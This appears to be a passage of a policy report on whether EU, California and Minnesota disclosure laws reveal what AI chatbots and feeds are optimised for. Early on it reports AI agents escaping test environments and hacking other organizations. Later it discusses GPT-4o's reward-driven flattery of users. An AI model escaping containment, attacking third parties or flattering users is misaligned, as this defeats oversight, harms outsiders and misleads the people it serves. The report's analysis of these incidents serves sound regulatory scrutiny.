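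The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have drafted their documentation. Mätzler adds that the office also asked companies with systemic-risk models about their risk duties.

The reported subjects were security and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a first request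 can receive a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

The Commission's tone sharpened after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organizations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. The follow-up questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

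*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests.

None of the reported questions concerns what a model was trained to maximize. The requests are confidential, however, so the AI Office may have asked for the full documentation and received a description of each company's reward signals. Security and hacking are also sensible priorities for a new regulator. Still, the agent incidents would be a good reason to ask about rewards. Rewarding an agent for completing a task, with no penalty for how it does so, could encourage it to break out of a test environment, and the training-process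 entry ought to show whether a model was trained this way.

The AI Office can easily ask providers what their models are designed to optimise for, but it needs skilled staff to check the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They called for the capacity to verify these declarations, giving computation and evaluation results as examples. A reward signal would be harder to verify than either, because an inspector would have to compare the company's description with its training code and the records of the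 training run.

The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations. This may be the most realistic way to discover a misleading entry, since the engineers who set the reward signals can recognize a description that leaves one out.

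## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

The public cannot read providers' documentation of what their models are designed to optimise for, but two laws require companies to publish information about their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose AI model. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post similar documentation since January 2026. Users' thumbs-up ratings and paid raters' choices are training data, so both laws cover the data used to create a chatbot's reward signals, but they do not require companies to disclose the signals themselves.

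### The EU template

Providers, including those whose open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover data from every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning", so a company cannot omit preference data merely because it used them only in post-training.

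Data used to create a reward signal could appear under three headings in the template. Under "User data", the provider answers yes or no on whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions with that model, "e.g. user input and prompts", and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it answers yes to the second, it describes those products in general terms. A thumbs-up rating is surely data from an interaction, but the template doesn't mention ratings. A company would answer yes to the first question whether it trained only on users' questions or also on their ratings.

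The heading "Synthetic data" covers training material produced by AI models. It expressly includes AI feedback used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some answers over others. A provider that used an AI model to judge answers should therefore answer yes under this heading and name that model, or describe it if it is not on the market. The provider does not have to publish the rules the judging model applied. A company that only had a model write extra mathematics exercises would also answer yes.

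The third heading, "Other sources of data", includes datasets labelled by people the provider hired and "human generated data through reinforcement learning", which presumably means raters' choices between answers. The provider must write a "narrative description" here and could easily explain what it told its raters to prefer, but the template doesn't require it to.

A provider seems to have a poor case for leaving its ratings out of the summary on the grounds that they trained a separate reward model and not the chatbot. The template lists feedback in reinforcement learning as training data, and such feedback commonly reaches a chatbot through a reward model.

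The European Commission limited the template to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The template does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources. For text, providers give the amount only as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. These limits suit the summary's main purpose of helping copyright holders and people whose personal data a company has used. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on pirated books needs a list of sources and has little use for the weights of reward signals.

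### Why a list of data does not reveal the reward

Two companies that train chatbots on user ratings could honestly publish the same summary of their training data, even if they reward different answers. Suppose each collects a million thumbs-up ratings on answers to health questions. The first rewards its chatbot for answers like the ones users liked. The second has doctors check the liked answers and penalizes any that were comforting but wrong. If a user asks about a mole that has changed shape, the first company might reward the answer "it's probably nothing", while the second might penalize it.

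The size ranges also do not show how much user ratings influence a model. If a company has 12 trillion tokens of text and adds 10 million rated conversations of 1,000 tokens each, its total grows by less than 0.1% and stays in the top range. The amount of data is also a poor guide to its influence, because once the company has trained a reward model on the ratings, it can use that model to score any number of new answers and give the scores any weight. The company's summary would be identical whether user ratings made up 5% or 50% of the reward, although that difference decided which answer won in the earlier business plan example.

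### California's twelve topics

Section 3111 of the California Civil Code, which contains AB 2013's disclosure duty, requires a developer to post documentation on its website before offering Californians a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" of one. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including GPT-4o. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the documentation must cover data used to train, test, validate and fine-tune a system.

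The twelve topics are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
- the approximate number of data points;
- the types of data points;
- copyright, trademark and patent protection;
- purchases and licences;
- personal information;
- aggregate consumer information;
- cleaning and other processing, with its purpose;
- the period of collection;
- the dates of first use;
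- synthetic data.

Two of these topics come fairly close to reward signals. The Emerging Technology Observatory summarizes the fourth topic as "types of data points or labels", and a thumbs-up is a label that a user attaches to an answer. The topic of intended purpose could reveal more, since a developer might write that it used ratings to make answers more accurate, or to make people enjoy the conversation. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and, as Sokhansanj points out, does not specify how detailed it must be. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own. Sokhansanj expects any enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, and wrote in January 2026 that the state's Attorney General had not issued guidance or taken action.

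### What companies have published in the EU

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have each published at least one EU summary. The table compares one from each: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company has updated for Grok 4.6.

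| Company | Data from user interactions | Ratings and preference data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "No" for the model itself, "Yes" for other products, with ChatGPT and Codex as examples | No mention |
| Anthropic | "Yes" for the model and for other products | "preference data used during reinforcement learning", and feedback through "thumbs" buttons |
| Google | Chats with Gemini Apps, among other data from Google's users | "human-preference data" in post-training |
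| Meta | "Yes" for the model and for other products, with Facebook and Instagram as examples | "ratings", as a way of curating data |
| SpaceXAI | "Yes" for the model and for other products, including chats with Grok | No mention |

OpenAI answered "No", but added that it may train GPT-6 Astra on people's use of ChatGPT. It seems to have interpreted the question as covering only the use of GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no ordinary users yet because it reached the EU market the day after the date on the summary. Anthropic dated its summary the day it released Claude Opus 5 and still answered "Yes", perhaps because it counts employees' use of internal versions. The companies may differ only in how they interpreted the question, but readers who compare their answers would conclude that they treat user data differently.

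OpenAI may still use ratings in training, although its summary for GPT-6 Astra does not mention them. On an undated page about its approach to data, OpenAI lists human feedback from trainers, employees and users among the things it trains its models on. The closest statement in the summary is that the company and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks".

Anthropic gives the most informative answer of the five. It writes that it may train on users' chats and coding sessions if they give feedback, for example through the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agree to share their data. On this wording, pressing the button gives Anthropic permission to use the conversation. It is unclear whether a thumbs-up also raised the reward for that kind of answer. Anthropic explains in a privacy notice that human reviewers judge answers on criteria such as "quality, helpfulness,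 safety, and accuracy". These criteria are broad, but they describe what the company wants raters to favor.

Google's summary refers to human-preference data in almost the same words as its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, so the legally required summary added no new information on this point. Google also uses one summary for a family of models, including eight that it names, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers cannot tell whether the preference data changed from one model to the next.

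Meta mentions ratings in its answer about illegal content, next to cleaning and filtering, so it probably means ratings of training material rather than of a chatbot's answers. It answered "No" under "Other sources of data", where the template puts labels from hired workers, but elsewhere in the document it says that outside vendors "curated and enriched" its data. It may have reported the vendors' labels under another heading, which the template permits.

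SpaceXAI writes in its mandatory summary that it trains on data from users and contractors, and that its "tutors" also create training data, for example by using the company's models to produce text and audio conversations. It does not mention whether the tutors rate or compare answers. In its model card for Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI discloses that it used reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", a detail missing from the mandatory summary.

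None of the five companies mentions AI feedback under synthetic data, although the template gives it as an example. OpenAI and SpaceXAI use nearly identical sentences to say that their synthetic data fills gaps where specialized training data is "comparatively scarce", so readers learn very little from these sentences about how either company trains its models.

### What companies have published in California

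OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in one short page. It lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The quoted phrase could refer to ratings, or equally to essays that trainers wrote as examples.

According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Anthropic's document is more structured and gives more context for each topic, but both companies describe their data only in general categories, such as data from users or human evaluators, and name no specific datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the document's formatting that a chatbot wrote it, and accuses Anthropic and its peers of not taking the law seriously. Headings and bulleted lists are weak evidence of who wrote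 a document, and one written by a chatbot could still be accurate.

Google also posted its documentation by 1 January, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Meta has a page whose headings follow the law's twelve topics without naming the law. Meta writes that labels on its data "might show things like sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings", and that it trains on people's interactions with its AI features. Under the heading on intended purpose, it says it wants these features to be "helpful, engaging and responsible". The word "engaging" is a hint about Meta's objective, but Meta could use it whether or not it rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking.

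xAI sued to block AB 2013. In January 2026 Sokhansanj contrasted it with the major developers that had already posted their documents, which implies that xAI had not posted one by then.

### How good the EU summaries are

The large developers were slow to comply. The AI Act requires a summary by the day a model reaches the market. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google launched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only brief descriptions of their data in model cards. Google dated its summary for Gemini 3 Pro July 2026, more than seven months after the release. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines.

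Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* assesses the five they found, mostly from smaller organizations. It scores transparency on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and usefulness on accessibility and comprehension, six qualities chosen from the literature on documentation quality. The researchers turned these qualities into 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given its name and contact details. They gave each check 0, 0.5 or 1 point and gave more weight to the more important ones.

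| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft may not have intended the Phi-4 document as its legal summary, since the company called it only a data summary. The method also has weaknesses. One person scored each document and another checked the scores, which is less independent than having two people score it separately, and the researchers decided themselves how much each check counted. Still, the results show that a willing provider can fill in the template well.

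High scores do not show that a provider has been open about its reward signals. Only 14 of the 242 checks concern user data, and all of them test how well a provider completed the template, which has no field for what the model is rewarded for. Four of the five documents got full marks for transparency about user data, probably because their providers reported using none and so had nothing to describe.

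The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the assessment. In its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published in August 2026, the average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It also includes 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, should have a summary but do not, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

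On this list, GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 gets C, and both get D+ for usefulness. Anthropic mentioned preference data and OpenAI did not, so someone who wanted to know about rewards would rank Claude Opus 5 higher. The grades are reasonable for their purpose, since most of the template covers topics such as web crawling and copyright.

The lab's findings on web crawling suggest that companies would give vague answers if the template added a field for reward signals. The template requires larger companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content. In August the lab found that no provider had named specific websites. OpenAI, for example, later wrote of "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". Companies that give categories when asked for names would probably write something like "helpfulness"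 when asked, more loosely, to describe their rewards. The AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty, according to a Euractiv report that the lab cites, and a fine for vague answers might lead companies to be more specific.

### What the summaries would have disclosed about GPT-4o

As with the technical documentation, OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish an EU summary for GPT-4o, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. AB 2013 was not yet in force either in April 2025, when OpenAI added user ratings to the reward. But suppose both laws had applied in full then.

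In the EU, OpenAI would have disclosed that it trained on data from users, and a summary as informative as Anthropic's would have mentioned preference data, but neither statement would have revealed that OpenAI had just added ratings to the reward. Providers must update a summary every six months if they train the model on additional data that changes the summary's contents, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". OpenAI could have argued that its summary was still correct because it had always collected ratings, and even a six-monthly update would have come too late.

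California's timing is better, because developers must post their documentation before they release a substantial modification. An update that noticeably changed how ChatGPT responded to users would probably count as one. But OpenAI's current page is so general that the company could have released such an update without revising the page.

Neither law would have required disclosure of how much the ratings counted. AB 2013 covers data used for testing, so it might have required a description of the A/B test data. But none of its twelve topics includes the test's results, and the EU template has no field for them. At best, a reader would have had a hint of the first GPT-4o fact and nothing on the other two.

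OpenAI wrote its summary for GPT-6 Astra to cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The company could add user ratings to the reward in a later release, or double their weight, and still rely on the summary it has already published.

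## Minnesota's ranking disclosure law and the Better Feeds bills

Since 1 July 2025, a Minnesota law has required social media platforms to publish how they weight certain signals when ranking content, and the results of some of their experiments on users. Training-data summaries contain neither kind of information. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has written a model bill that would require companies to disclose more about their weights, how they evaluate their product teams, and the long-term effects of changes to their feeds. Legislators in Alabama, Illinois and Minnesota introduced versions of it in 2026.

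### What the Minnesota law requires

The law covers platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.32 Scope; Exclusions*. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), each platform must post on its website:

- how it limits excessive interactions, such as the number of messages an account can send in an hour;
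- how it assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how it weights these assessments "in relation to other signals" in its ranking;
- statistics on time spent and on each kind of interaction, at eight percentiles from the 10th to the 99.9th;
- how many notifications it sends, including between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.;
- all product experiments on 1,000 or more users, with some of the results.

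The duty to explain weighting comes closest to requiring platforms to state their objective, but it focuses on quality and preferences. The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions* limits expressed preferences to a user's considered and unambiguous choices, and excludes time spent, comments and reshares. A platform therefore can't present viewing time as a preference its users have expressed.

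Suppose a video platform bases 15% of each video's score on survey ratings and topics users have asked for, and 85% on predicted viewing time. It would have to explain how the weights of these two parts compare, so readers would learn that users' stated wishes count for little. But the platform could call the 85% "other signals" without mentioning viewing time. It could probably also avoid percentages, since the law requires an explanation but not figures. The law doesn't define quality either, so each platform supplies its own definition, much as platforms do with "main parameters" under the Digital Services Act.

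The usage statistics are useful because averages hide the heaviest users. If half of a platform's account holders spend less than 20 minutes a day on it and one in a hundred spends more than seven hours, the average may look harmless. A jump in the heaviest users' time after a change in ranking would not prove what the platform optimizes for, but it would give researchers and officials a good reason to ask. The figures must cover account holders everywhere, a requirement that NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, calls "unreasonably burdensome".

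The law defines a user as someone located in Minnesota, so the threshold for reporting experiments appears to count only Minnesotans. On that reading, a platform with 2 million users in the state would have to report a test on 1% of them (20,000 people) but not a test on 0.04% (800 people), even if the smaller test also included a million people elsewhere.

The law also requires platforms to publish experiment results on how much users view or engage with content that they consider high or low quality, that fits or conflicts with their expressed preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. Suppose a test of a new ranking raises viewing time by 6%, while the share of viewing that goes to videos users rate highly falls from 40% to 36%. The platform would have to publish the fall in that share. It could apparently leave out the gain in viewing time, which may be the reason it launched the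 new ranking. The law sets no deadline for posting results after an experiment ends.

Ravi Iyer, who helped design the law, wrote in The Boston Globe's *Surgeon General wants social media limits* (2024) that it would force platforms to disclose the results of their user experiments and how their algorithms prioritize what users see. The final text is narrower on both points. The original bill also went beyond disclosure. Users could choose heightened protections that barred platforms from using features that encourage more use, such as endless feeds and autoplay, according to a summary from the Minnesota House of Representatives.

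Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.34 Enforcement Authority* (2025) does not give people harmed by a violation the right to sue.

### What platforms have posted and what changed in 2026

Meta, Snapchat and X were due to begin publishing this information on 1 July 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). No platform appears to have posted it. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, sued to block the law on 30 June, and MediaPost later reported that Minnesota was delaying enforcement. It is therefore unclear whether platforms would describe their weighting in numbers or in a general statement about valuing quality.

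In May 2026, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amended the law to require platforms, from 1 July 2027, to explain how they estimate the ages of their account holders. It did not change the duties on ranking or experiments.

The same act will prohibit platforms from using the personal information of children aged 15 or younger to select or prioritize posts in their feeds, with an exception for accounts they have chosen to follow. A feed that ranked posts by their popularity among all users would apparently remain legal, because the act restricts the data used to rank a child's feed but not what the platform optimizes the feed for.

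### The model bill and its state versions

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* turns the recommendations of the institute's *Better Feeds* report, which Cooper and Arnao summarized, into statutory language. It sets requirements for disclosure and design. By default, feeds that use personal data would have to maximize "long-term user value", which the bill defines by users' considered, forward-looking preferences. Users would also get controls over the kinds of items they see.

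| Bill | Sponsors | What it takes from the model | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama HB 171 | Robbins | Inputs, aggregated weights and user controls | Introduced at the start of the 2026 session |
| Illinois SB 3454 | Rezin | Nearly everything | Sent to a subcommittee on 18 February 2026 |
| Minnesota SF 4380 | Maye Quade and others | Nearly everything | Introduced in March 2026 |
| Minnesota HF 3980 | Bahner and others | A version of the same bill for the House | Introduced in 2026 |

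None of these bills appears to have become law. The Illinois General Assembly set a committee deadline of 27 March for SB 3454 and recorded no later action that spring. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* described the Minnesota bills as the year's most significant effort of this kind, but the act the governor signed in May contains none of their provisions on weights, team metrics or holdouts. Legislators from both parties sponsored the bills, Republicans in Alabama and Illinois and Democrats in Minnesota.

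The Alabama bill covers only social media, but the model bill applies to any website or app, of any size, that does business in the state and uses personal data to select or rank items. A small online bookshop that suggested novels based on past purchases would have to publish its weights, keep a holdout group and pay for a yearly audit. Minnesota's existing threshold of 10,000 account holders would be a sensible addition.

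Penalties also differ. The model bill lets each user sue for at least $5,000 per violation, and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) keeps that amount. A company with a million users in the state could therefore owe $5 billion for describing one input vaguely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) leaves out the fixed damages and treats violations as consumer fraud.

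### Inputs and weights in four groups

A platform would have to publish a list of its recommender systems, a description of every input and its data source, and the weights, sorted into four "quartile groups" by their importance to the system's output. If "quartile" has its ordinary meaning, each group would hold a quarter of the weights.

The table shows an invented video feed with eight predicted actions. Multiplying each action's weight by its average probability gives the points that action adds to a typical video. Group 1 is the most important.

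| Predicted action | Weight | Average probability | Average points | Group by points | Group by weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the video | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 | 3 |
| Comment | 15 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Share | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| Follow the creator | 30 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 3 | 1 |
| Say in a survey that it was worthwhile | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3 | 4 |
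| Open the comments | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| Save | 4 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 4 | 2 |

If the platform groups its weights by points, the public learns that finishing and commenting matter most and that survey answers matter less than likes. This is much more than TikTok's Help Center discloses. If the platform groups them by weight alone, finishing a video falls in the third group, even though it accounts for half of the average score. The bill's phrase "relative importance in contributing to the system's output" favours grouping by points, but the official who writes the detailed rules should settle this. The official should also specify where to group penalties, such as a negative weight for a predicted "not interested".

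Even grouping by points can hide an important change while revealing a trivial one. Suppose the company doubles the weight of finishing a video from 2 to 4. Finishing a video then accounts for 68% of the average score, up from 51%, but every action stays in the same group, so the published list doesn't change. If the company instead halves the weight of a follow, the average score falls by only 0.03 points, but the follow drops into the bottom group, so the list changes.

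A company could also make its list look better by adding signals with very little weight. If it added eight of them, the original eight actions would fill the top two groups. The survey answer would move up from the third group to the second without gaining any influence on the feed.

Alabama's HB 171 would require platforms to disclose weights "in aggregate" without copying the model's four groups, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026). The institute called this the strongest proposal in the country for making such parameters understandable. It argues that a complete list of inputs with aggregated weights would show whether a platform relies most heavily on clicks, likes and other engagement. This is right for the feed in the table, where anyone could see that finishing and commenting come first, but not by how much.

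### Team metrics and holdout results

Each year, a platform would also have to disclose the objectives, key results and performance metrics it uses to evaluate the product teams that design its recommender systems. The institute reasons in the model bill's findings that the public can learn what a feed is for from these team metrics, without a long list of technical measures. It also expects disclosure to push companies toward better metrics, because few would want to make public that they reward staff for keeping people scrolling.

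The subject had already come up in the US Senate by 2021, when Senator Chris Coons cited testimony by the technology critic Tristan Harris in a question reproduced in Meta's written answers (Meta, 2021). Harris said that Facebook judged its teams by the number of sessions and the growth in people active over seven days, not by time spent on the site. A team judged by sessions can succeed by sending more notifications, each of which may start a new session, without changing a ranking weight.

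To measure long-term effects, the model bill requires at least one holdout group that lasts twelve months or more. The platform would publish its measures of long-term user value every year, with results for the holdout group and for all other users. An independent auditor paid by the company would check the assessments and the published results.

Suppose 62% of the holdout group say their time on the platform was well spent, compared with 57% of other users. The public would learn that the year's changes, taken together, had made the feed worse by this measure, but not which change was responsible. One update may have raised the figure by 3 points and another lowered it by 8, and separating their effects would take more than one holdout group.

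The company also chooses its own measures of long-term value, within the bill's definition. An auditor could confirm that the 62% and 57% were correct but would have no clear duty to assess whether the survey question was good. The required results leave out engagement, so readers might not see that the same changes had increased viewing time unless the teams' key results included that figure.

Holdouts can delay safety improvements for the users in them. TikTok's control group, for example, reportedly went without protections against repeated exposure to harmful subjects. To address this, the model bill lets officials exempt changes that reduce "direct and immediate harms" without increasing engagement or revenue. But a change that made a feed safer and also increased engagement could not qualify, so users in the holdout might have to wait a year for it.

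### Whether a chatbot's answer is an "item"

The model bill's definition of an online platform includes any website or app, so it would cover the app of a chatbot that remembers past conversations and uses them in its answers. The company would have to disclose its inputs and weights if the chatbot used personal data to determine the "selection, order, rank, or relative prominence of items". The bill exempts certain search queries that the company does not store with the user's data, but this exemption would do little for a chatbot with a memory. Another definition in the bill lists "search queries" and "prompts" separately, which suggests that its drafters considered them different.

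The bill defines an item as "any media eligible for display by a recommender system" and gives text as one example. Suppose a user asks for dinner ideas, and the chatbot has stored the fact that she is a vegetarian. It lists three restaurants with links and then writes her a lentil recipe. The links are items because they existed before she asked, and the software chose and ordered them partly using her personal data. The recipe did not exist until the model wrote it, so it was not already eligible for display, and the better reading is that the bill does not cover it.

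The bill limits "weights" to settings that control the output "at a high level", which seems intended to exclude a language model's billions of parameters. Otherwise, one could argue that each word is an item because the model selects it from a fixed vocabulary, and the parameters would then presumably be the weights.

The argument for coverage is stronger if the chatbot drafts several answers and a scoring model picks the one to display, because the model then selects among existing drafts, much as a feed's ranking formula selects among posts. If the scoring model used the user's personal data, the company would have to describe the model's inputs and weights. However, chatbots do not ordinarily run a reward model during conversations, so this argument would apply to few of the reward signals used in post-training.

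Even if every answer were an item, the company could argue that it need only disclose the weights "used in each algorithmic recommender system", and that the live chatbot does not use the reward weights from its training. If that argument failed, the four groups would still be too coarse. Suppose four reward signals count for 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the total, and the company changes these shares to 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%. User ratings rise from 20% to 40% but stay in the second group. With the scores from the earlier business plan example, and with the two smallest signals scoring both answers equally, this change makes the flattering answer win instead of the candid one.

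Minnesota's existing law excludes ChatGPT more clearly. Under its definitions, a social media platform lets account holders create, share and view user-generated content, mainly for social purposes, and an algorithmic ranking system chooses content "from a set of information". A newly written answer does not come from such a set.

The Minnesota law could still apply to experiments on a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok on X. The law defines content as any media that a user reads or engages with on the platform, regardless of who or what produced it. If X tested two versions of Grok on 5,000 Minnesotans and recorded which answers they marked as good, it would arguably have to publish how the versions compared, because those users had indicated which content was high quality.

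A duty like this, extended to ChatGPT, would have covered the April 2025 A/B test (the third GPT-4o fact) if at least 1,000 Minnesotans took part. The model bill would require less disclosure about this test because its rules for experiments cover only holdouts of at least a year, and OpenAI withdrew the faulty version within days.

### Whether a thumbs-up is engagement

The model bill distinguishes engagement data from "high-value data", which a company may use to measure long-term user value. High-value data include survey answers and ratings that users explicitly select, as long as they are "not engagement data". Engagement covers interactions with items, including "indications of approval or disapproval" such as likes and upvotes.

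If a chatbot's answer counts as an item, a thumbs-up is an indication of approval and therefore engagement. The company could not count it as high-value data, and a default model trained only to earn thumbs-ups would break the rule on defaults. GPT-4o's flattery suggests that treating a thumbs-up as engagement is sensible, because users gave good ratings to answers that served them badly.

A company might avoid this result by placing the question "Was this answer useful?" above the buttons. The bill defines survey data as users' responses to questions the platform poses, and excludes them from engagement data. Tapping a thumb button would then arguably count as high-value data. A better definition would depend on what the user had been able to consider, for example by separating an instant reaction from an answer given a week later.

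If the chatbot's answer is not an item, a thumbs-up is not an interaction with an item, so it falls outside the definition of engagement. It would then be an explicit rating, which the company could treat as high-value data when measuring the quality of its restaurant suggestions. This reading of "item" would therefore exempt a chatbot's answers from the bill and also give its thumbs-up ratings a better status than a like on a social network.

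Paid raters' choices between answers are the main source of many reward models, but they would probably count as neither engagement nor high-value data. The bill's definition of a user excludes anyone acting as an agent of the platform's operator, which probably describes people the company hires to judge answers.

### Whether team metrics cover post-training

The duty to publish team metrics applies to "product teams responsible for algorithmic recommender system design". That would include a team that designs a chatbot's shopping suggestions, but not a post-training team that only shapes how the model writes, if the model's answers are not items. A company might also argue that post-training is research and that the people who do it are not a product team.

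If the post-training team also teaches the model which web sources to cite or which products to list first, it would be at least partly responsible for a recommender system. The bill requires a company to disclose the metrics it uses to evaluate such teams, and does not limit this duty to their work on recommendations. The company might therefore have to publish that it judges the team by thumbs-up rates or weekly users, even though the weights on its reward signals would stay private.

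For this reason, team metrics might reveal more about chatbots than the bill's rules on weights. A yearly statement that OpenAI judged a team by user ratings would have been a useful warning, but it would not have shown that OpenAI had added those ratings to GPT-4o's reward in April 2025 or how much they counted.

### Gaming, trade secrets and misleading weights

Minnesota's law requires platforms to explain how they assess and weight content, which is much less than disclosing their code. Paul Taske of NetChoice described it as requiring disclosure of the specific algorithms that platforms use, and told The Minnesota Star Tribune that publishing algorithms could help bad actors and make US companies less competitive. But a spammer who read that quality made up 15% of a score would still have to work out how the platform measured quality.

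A spammer would learn more from the model bill's four groups. If comments were in the top group, the spammer would know to post things that provoke comments. The institute does not mention gaming in the bill's findings. The risk seems manageable for feeds, because groups are harder to exploit than exact numbers and people who make a living from social media already test what works.

NetChoice argues in its complaint that platforms would have to "divulge extremely valuable and confidential information", as quoted in MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*. Neither section 325M.33 nor the model bill exempts trade secrets. To address this concern, the institute proposes requiring grouped weights and high-level metrics instead of technical details. This is persuasive for weights, because a rival who learned that comments were in the top group would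 still lack the prediction models and the user data behind them.

Team objectives are more sensitive. Parents would want to know if a company aimed to raise daily use among teenagers by 10%, for example, but disclosing that goal would also show competitors where the company planned to grow. Withrow and Weissmann would rather give independent experts controlled access to algorithms and data, which they consider less intrusive than general disclosure. They add that some proprietary data may be unsuitable for sharing even with these experts, and that a law would have to settle who is liable if researchers leak what they receive. Controlled access would protect a growth target better than publication, but parents would not learn of the target unless the experts could publish what they found.

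Weights can mislead people, as when readers of X's code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The institute's wording helps if companies group signals by their contribution to the output, so that rare actions don't look dominant just because they have large weights. The findings also give independent experts the job of explaining the disclosures to consumers, but experts can't recover information that the grouping removes. Publishing each signal's average share of the score, rounded to the nearest 10%, would keep the exact weights private while still showing that the share for finishing a video rose from 50% to 70% in the feed above.

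NetChoice also objects to the purpose of disclosure, calling the Minnesota law a "backdoor" for pressing websites to deliver speech as the state prefers. The institute openly hopes that disclosure will change what companies reward, and its model bill would also dictate what a default feed must maximize. A state that wanted only to inform the public could adopt the duties on inputs, weights, team metrics and experiments and let companies choose the objective.

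## US state laws on companion chatbots

Minnesota's ranking law and the Better Feeds bills cover few of a chatbot's answers, because their drafters had in mind software that ranks existing items. State laws on companion chatbots instead regulate the conversations themselves. They mostly restrict what a chatbot may tell users, especially children, and require notices and plans for helping users who mention suicide. None of the laws examined below expressly requires a company to disclose what it rewarded its chatbot for in training.

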